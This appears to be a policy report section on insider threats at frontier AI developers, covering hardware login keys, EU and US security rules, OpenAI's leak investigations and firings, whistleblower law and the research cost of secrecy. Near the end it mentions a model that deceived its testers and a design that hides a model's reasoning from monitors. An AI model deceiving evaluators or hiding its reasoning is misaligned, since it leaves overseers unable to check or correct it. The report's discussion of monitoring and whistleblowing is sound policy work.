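A hardware login key protects an employee even if a fake website fools them. When the employee registers the key with a site, the key creates a secret that it uses only at that site's address, so a thief gets nothing usable from a fake login page. A six-digit code is weaker because the employee can type it into the fake page and the thief can immediately enter it on the real one.

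Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring hardware keys in early 2017. In 2022, three employees of the internet company Cloudflare typed their passwords into a fake page, but the company said its hardware keys stopped the attackers from logging in. Both claims come from the companies themselves, not from controlled trials, but the way the keys work makes the claims believable. UC San Diego reports that the phishing researchers also recommend two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct site.

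Security keys can't stop a thief from using a token stolen after login, as researchers did at OpenAI. A caller may also pretend to have lost a key and persuade the help desk to replace it, so the company should check the caller's identity face to face or through a manager who knows them. Keys also don't help when a stranger approaches an employee at a playground. AI developers should give every employee a key first, then use training for conversations and reporting, which no device can handle.

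### What governments require

Official rules ask for much less than this guidance recommends.

| Text | Does it bind AI developers? | What it asks for about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice, security chapter (2025) | No, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding | Names insiders; calls for background checks and training |
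| California's SB 53 (2025) | Yes, for large developers of frontier models | Covers "internal" parties; leaves the choice of controls to the company |
| US memorandum NSPM-11 (June 2026) | No; it directs federal agencies | Does not name insiders; offers possible help with vetting |
| White House accord (September 2026) | No | Press reports describe internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no specific insider measures |

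The EU code is the most specific. Signatories agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased model weights, and to train staff to recognize and report insider threats. They may instead use other measures that protect the weights equally well. A developer that doesn't sign must still provide adequate cybersecurity under the AI Act if the law considers its model to pose systemic risk.

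SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company stops internal or external parties from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a company can comply easily if its framework promises little.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing" companies. It could still affect developers that sell to the government, because its terms will probably become contract requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so the public text may not include everything the government wants.

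A 2011 executive order requires US federal agencies that handle classified information to run insider-threat programs, and a separate rule extends the requirement to defense contractors. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains that the order covers paper documents and physical access as well as computers. These rules would require an AI developer cleared for classified work to run a program for that work, but not for its commercial models.

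SB 53 and the EU code's vetting measure both focus on unreleased weights. Neither specifically requires a developer to protect an unpublished training method that a researcher could explain in conversation.

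## Can a company guard its secrets without silencing dissent or harming research?

An engineer who sends an internal report outside the company may be selling it to a competitor or warning a regulator that a new model is dangerous. The two transfers can look the same in the company's logs, and software that blocks one will also block the other. If the company treats every such transfer as theft, it may stop hearing from whistleblowers, the people who report dangers or wrongdoing they learn about at work, including problems with the company's own security.

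### OpenAI's disputes in 2023 and 2024

According to a 2024 New York Times report, an outsider took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and executives told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. The executives believed that the hacker was a private individual and had taken no customer data.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI safety researcher, feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and gave it to some board members after an intrusion at the company, according to NDTV. He later said the company formally warned him for going to the board, and that someone in human resources called his worry about Chinese espionage racist.

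OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also says OpenAI told him the security memo was a major reason it fired him rather than warning him again. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure. It disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the intrusion and told its board before he joined.

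Each side could be partly right, since Aschenbrenner did send an internal document outside the company and had already annoyed its managers. His colleagues couldn't tell which mattered more, and some may have concluded that warning the board about spies was risky.

A month later, reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, promises not to criticize the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. A company can drop these agreements without weakening its security, because a separate confidentiality agreement already covers its secrets. The non-disparagement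 agreement only adds a ban on criticism, even criticism that reveals nothing secret.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to block criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization. They accepted that trade secrets need protection, but asked companies not to punish people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

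### Leak investigations in 2025 and 2026

Meta said in February 2025 that it had fired roughly 20 employees for leaking. Much more is known about an investigation at OpenAI in September 2026, because the people the company fired have described it publicly.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1. The case began after the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, security staff called in the three researchers and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats on the encrypted app Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist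 at the nonprofit Redwood Research.

Korbak and Balesni had jobs that involved talking to outsiders. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Balesni was promoting an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says OpenAI had authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his proposal. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say she had received access to the email for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny leaking, and Greenblatt denies being the source of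 the article.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. It told NPR that they did so more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation found a breach beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. It also said that Signal was not an approved app but was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it accuses them of mishandling, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation.

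OpenAI had good reasons to take leaks seriously. Its security staff had found a recorder hidden in a conference room the day before the dismissals. It may also have evidence against the three that it cannot properly publish. But the facts now public do not show misconduct. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, which is plausible, but they also prevent the company from checking what someone told an outsider.

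The three fired researchers say former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organizations. They are not neutral, and no survey has tested the claim, but several former employees quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* expect the same effect. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information and to explain what the three had shared and with whom. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the lawmakers wanted answers by November 13.

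### What the law protects

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, gives whistleblowers two levels of protection, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It protects any employee who reports a violation of the act. Only "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The act defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

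SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, protects a covered employee who reports a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix it, but it does not list journalists or outside evaluators. Even if OpenAI's three researchers are right about everything, the law would probably not protect their conversations with Greenblatt, though it might protect any warnings they gave their managers.

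Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law's narrow definition of a covered employee. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger may not know whether the law protects her.

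Retaliation is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. California's SB 53 helps employees in such disputes. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. An employee who wins can also recover attorney's fees.

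Two federal rules offer narrower protection to people who report violations. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not stop their employer from firing them. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids anyone from obstructing reports to the agency about possible securities violations, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies, but a dangerous model is not by itself a securities violation.

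In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reporting violations of the AI Act, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered those reports since August 2026. The directive protects people who go public if they have already reported the problem and the authorities have not acted in time, or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. A researcher in San Francisco can use the channel but may not be protected by European employment law afterward.

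The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide. It would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, the subject of Aschenbrenner's memo. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

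Congress could also weaken the state protections. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin says Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would override most of the leading state AI laws, though he does not say whether it would affect SB 53's employment rules.

The table shows how these laws apply to an employee who gives a regulator a memo about a model's risks, gives a reporter the same memo, or gives anyone the model's weights.

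| Law | Risk memo to a regulator | Same memo to a reporter | Weights to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protects reports of violations; protects reports of catastrophic danger only from covered employees | No protection | No realistic protection |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Immunity for a confidential report of a suspected violation of law | No immunity | No immunity, except perhaps for a confidential report to an official or lawyer |
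| SEC rule | Applies if the regulator is the SEC and the memo concerns securities violations | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| EU directive | Protects reports of violations of the laws it covers | Protects some disclosures, mainly as a last resort | Only if handing over the weights was necessary to reveal a violation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Would protect reports of violations, security weaknesses and serious dangers | Would not protect | Would not protect |

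The law is right to treat the weights differently, because an employee can describe a danger in a few pages, and an official who needs to test the model can ask the company for supervised access. The memo to a reporter is harder to judge. It might contain no trade secret, yet a California company could still fire the person who sent it. The European rule seems better, since officials sometimes ignore warnings. But it leaves one worried employee to decide when going to the press is the only option left, and a foreign agent could pose as a sympathetic journalist.

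### What secrecy does to research

NDTV reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff from a field with academic roots and partly because sharing ideas leads to breakthroughs. Openness also helps people find mistakes. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the lawmakers' letter. They could give that warning only because they knew how the tests worked.

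The argument for restricting access is that a spy on the staff or an intruder can also get at anything every employee can read, as the theft of the GPT-4 details showed.

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. These sources are anonymous, and people who lose an internal argument may remember it unfairly. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. Some of the weaknesses the sources described had little to do with openness. Three people said employees often modified the sandboxes used for testing models without anyone checking the changes for security flaws. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly, which takes time but does not stop employees from sharing ideas.

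Without measurements from AI developers, the best evidence comes from other fields, where studies suggest that secrecy has a cost:

- During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 inventors to keep their applications secret. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders kept the technology out of public view but also reduced later inventions that built on it.
- Fiona Murray and colleagues studied agreements that made it easier for academics to use certain genetically engineered mice. Research using the mice increased afterward and explored more new directions.
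- Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual biologists received and found that employers who let scientists publish tended to offer lower pay. A secretive company may therefore have to pay more for the same person.

All three concern secrecy toward outsiders. Restricting what internal teams can share may hurt a company's research less than that, because the most useful colleagues can still talk to each other. It may also hurt more, because people working on the same model cannot. A developer could find out by recording how often teams repeat one another's experiments and how long researchers wait for access, before and after it creates a compartment.

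### Arrangements that protect both

Whistleblowers need a contact outside the accused manager's control. When OpenAI investigated Sam Altman's conduct after the board briefly removed him in 2023, employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. A company could hire an outside law firm to receive concerns and report to independent directors. Staff should be able to reach the firm from a personal phone, because a form submitted on a monitored laptop isn't really anonymous. They should also be able to identify a document without copying it. The firm could then ask the directors to obtain it, so that nothing leaves the company through an employee's private account.

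Embedded evaluators are a poor substitute under OpenAI's current terms. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. According to Zvi, Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff, but an employee who is afraid of the company will not want it to arrange the meeting.

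The team that handles safety complaints should not let leak investigators see who made them, or a search for a leaker can become a search for critics. Before the company dismisses anyone for mishandling information, an outside lawyer or retired judge should ask both teams for their records and determine whether a written rule forbade the conduct at the time, whether the company has tolerated the same conduct from others, and whether it would have fired someone who had never complained. The company can suspend the employee's access on full pay in the meantime, so the review need not put secrets at risk. The employee should then receive the reasons in writing.

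Clear rules for outside contacts would prevent some of these disputes. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to explain how employees may work with safety organizations. A useful policy would list the approved people and topics and provide a messaging system that keeps records. An employee who followed it could prove what they had said, and the company would have less reason to ask for their phone.

Finally, a developer can keep its weights under the strictest controls while letting many more people read its safety findings. Most employees can learn that a model deceived its testers without learning how to build the model. Separating the two kinds of information is harder when the secret is itself the danger, as with a design that hides a model's reasoning. The company could then write one document for all technical staff and outside evaluators on how much less of the model's reasoning they can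 monitor, and another explaining the design to the few people who need it. Someone outside the product team should check that the first document has not left out the danger along with the details of the design.
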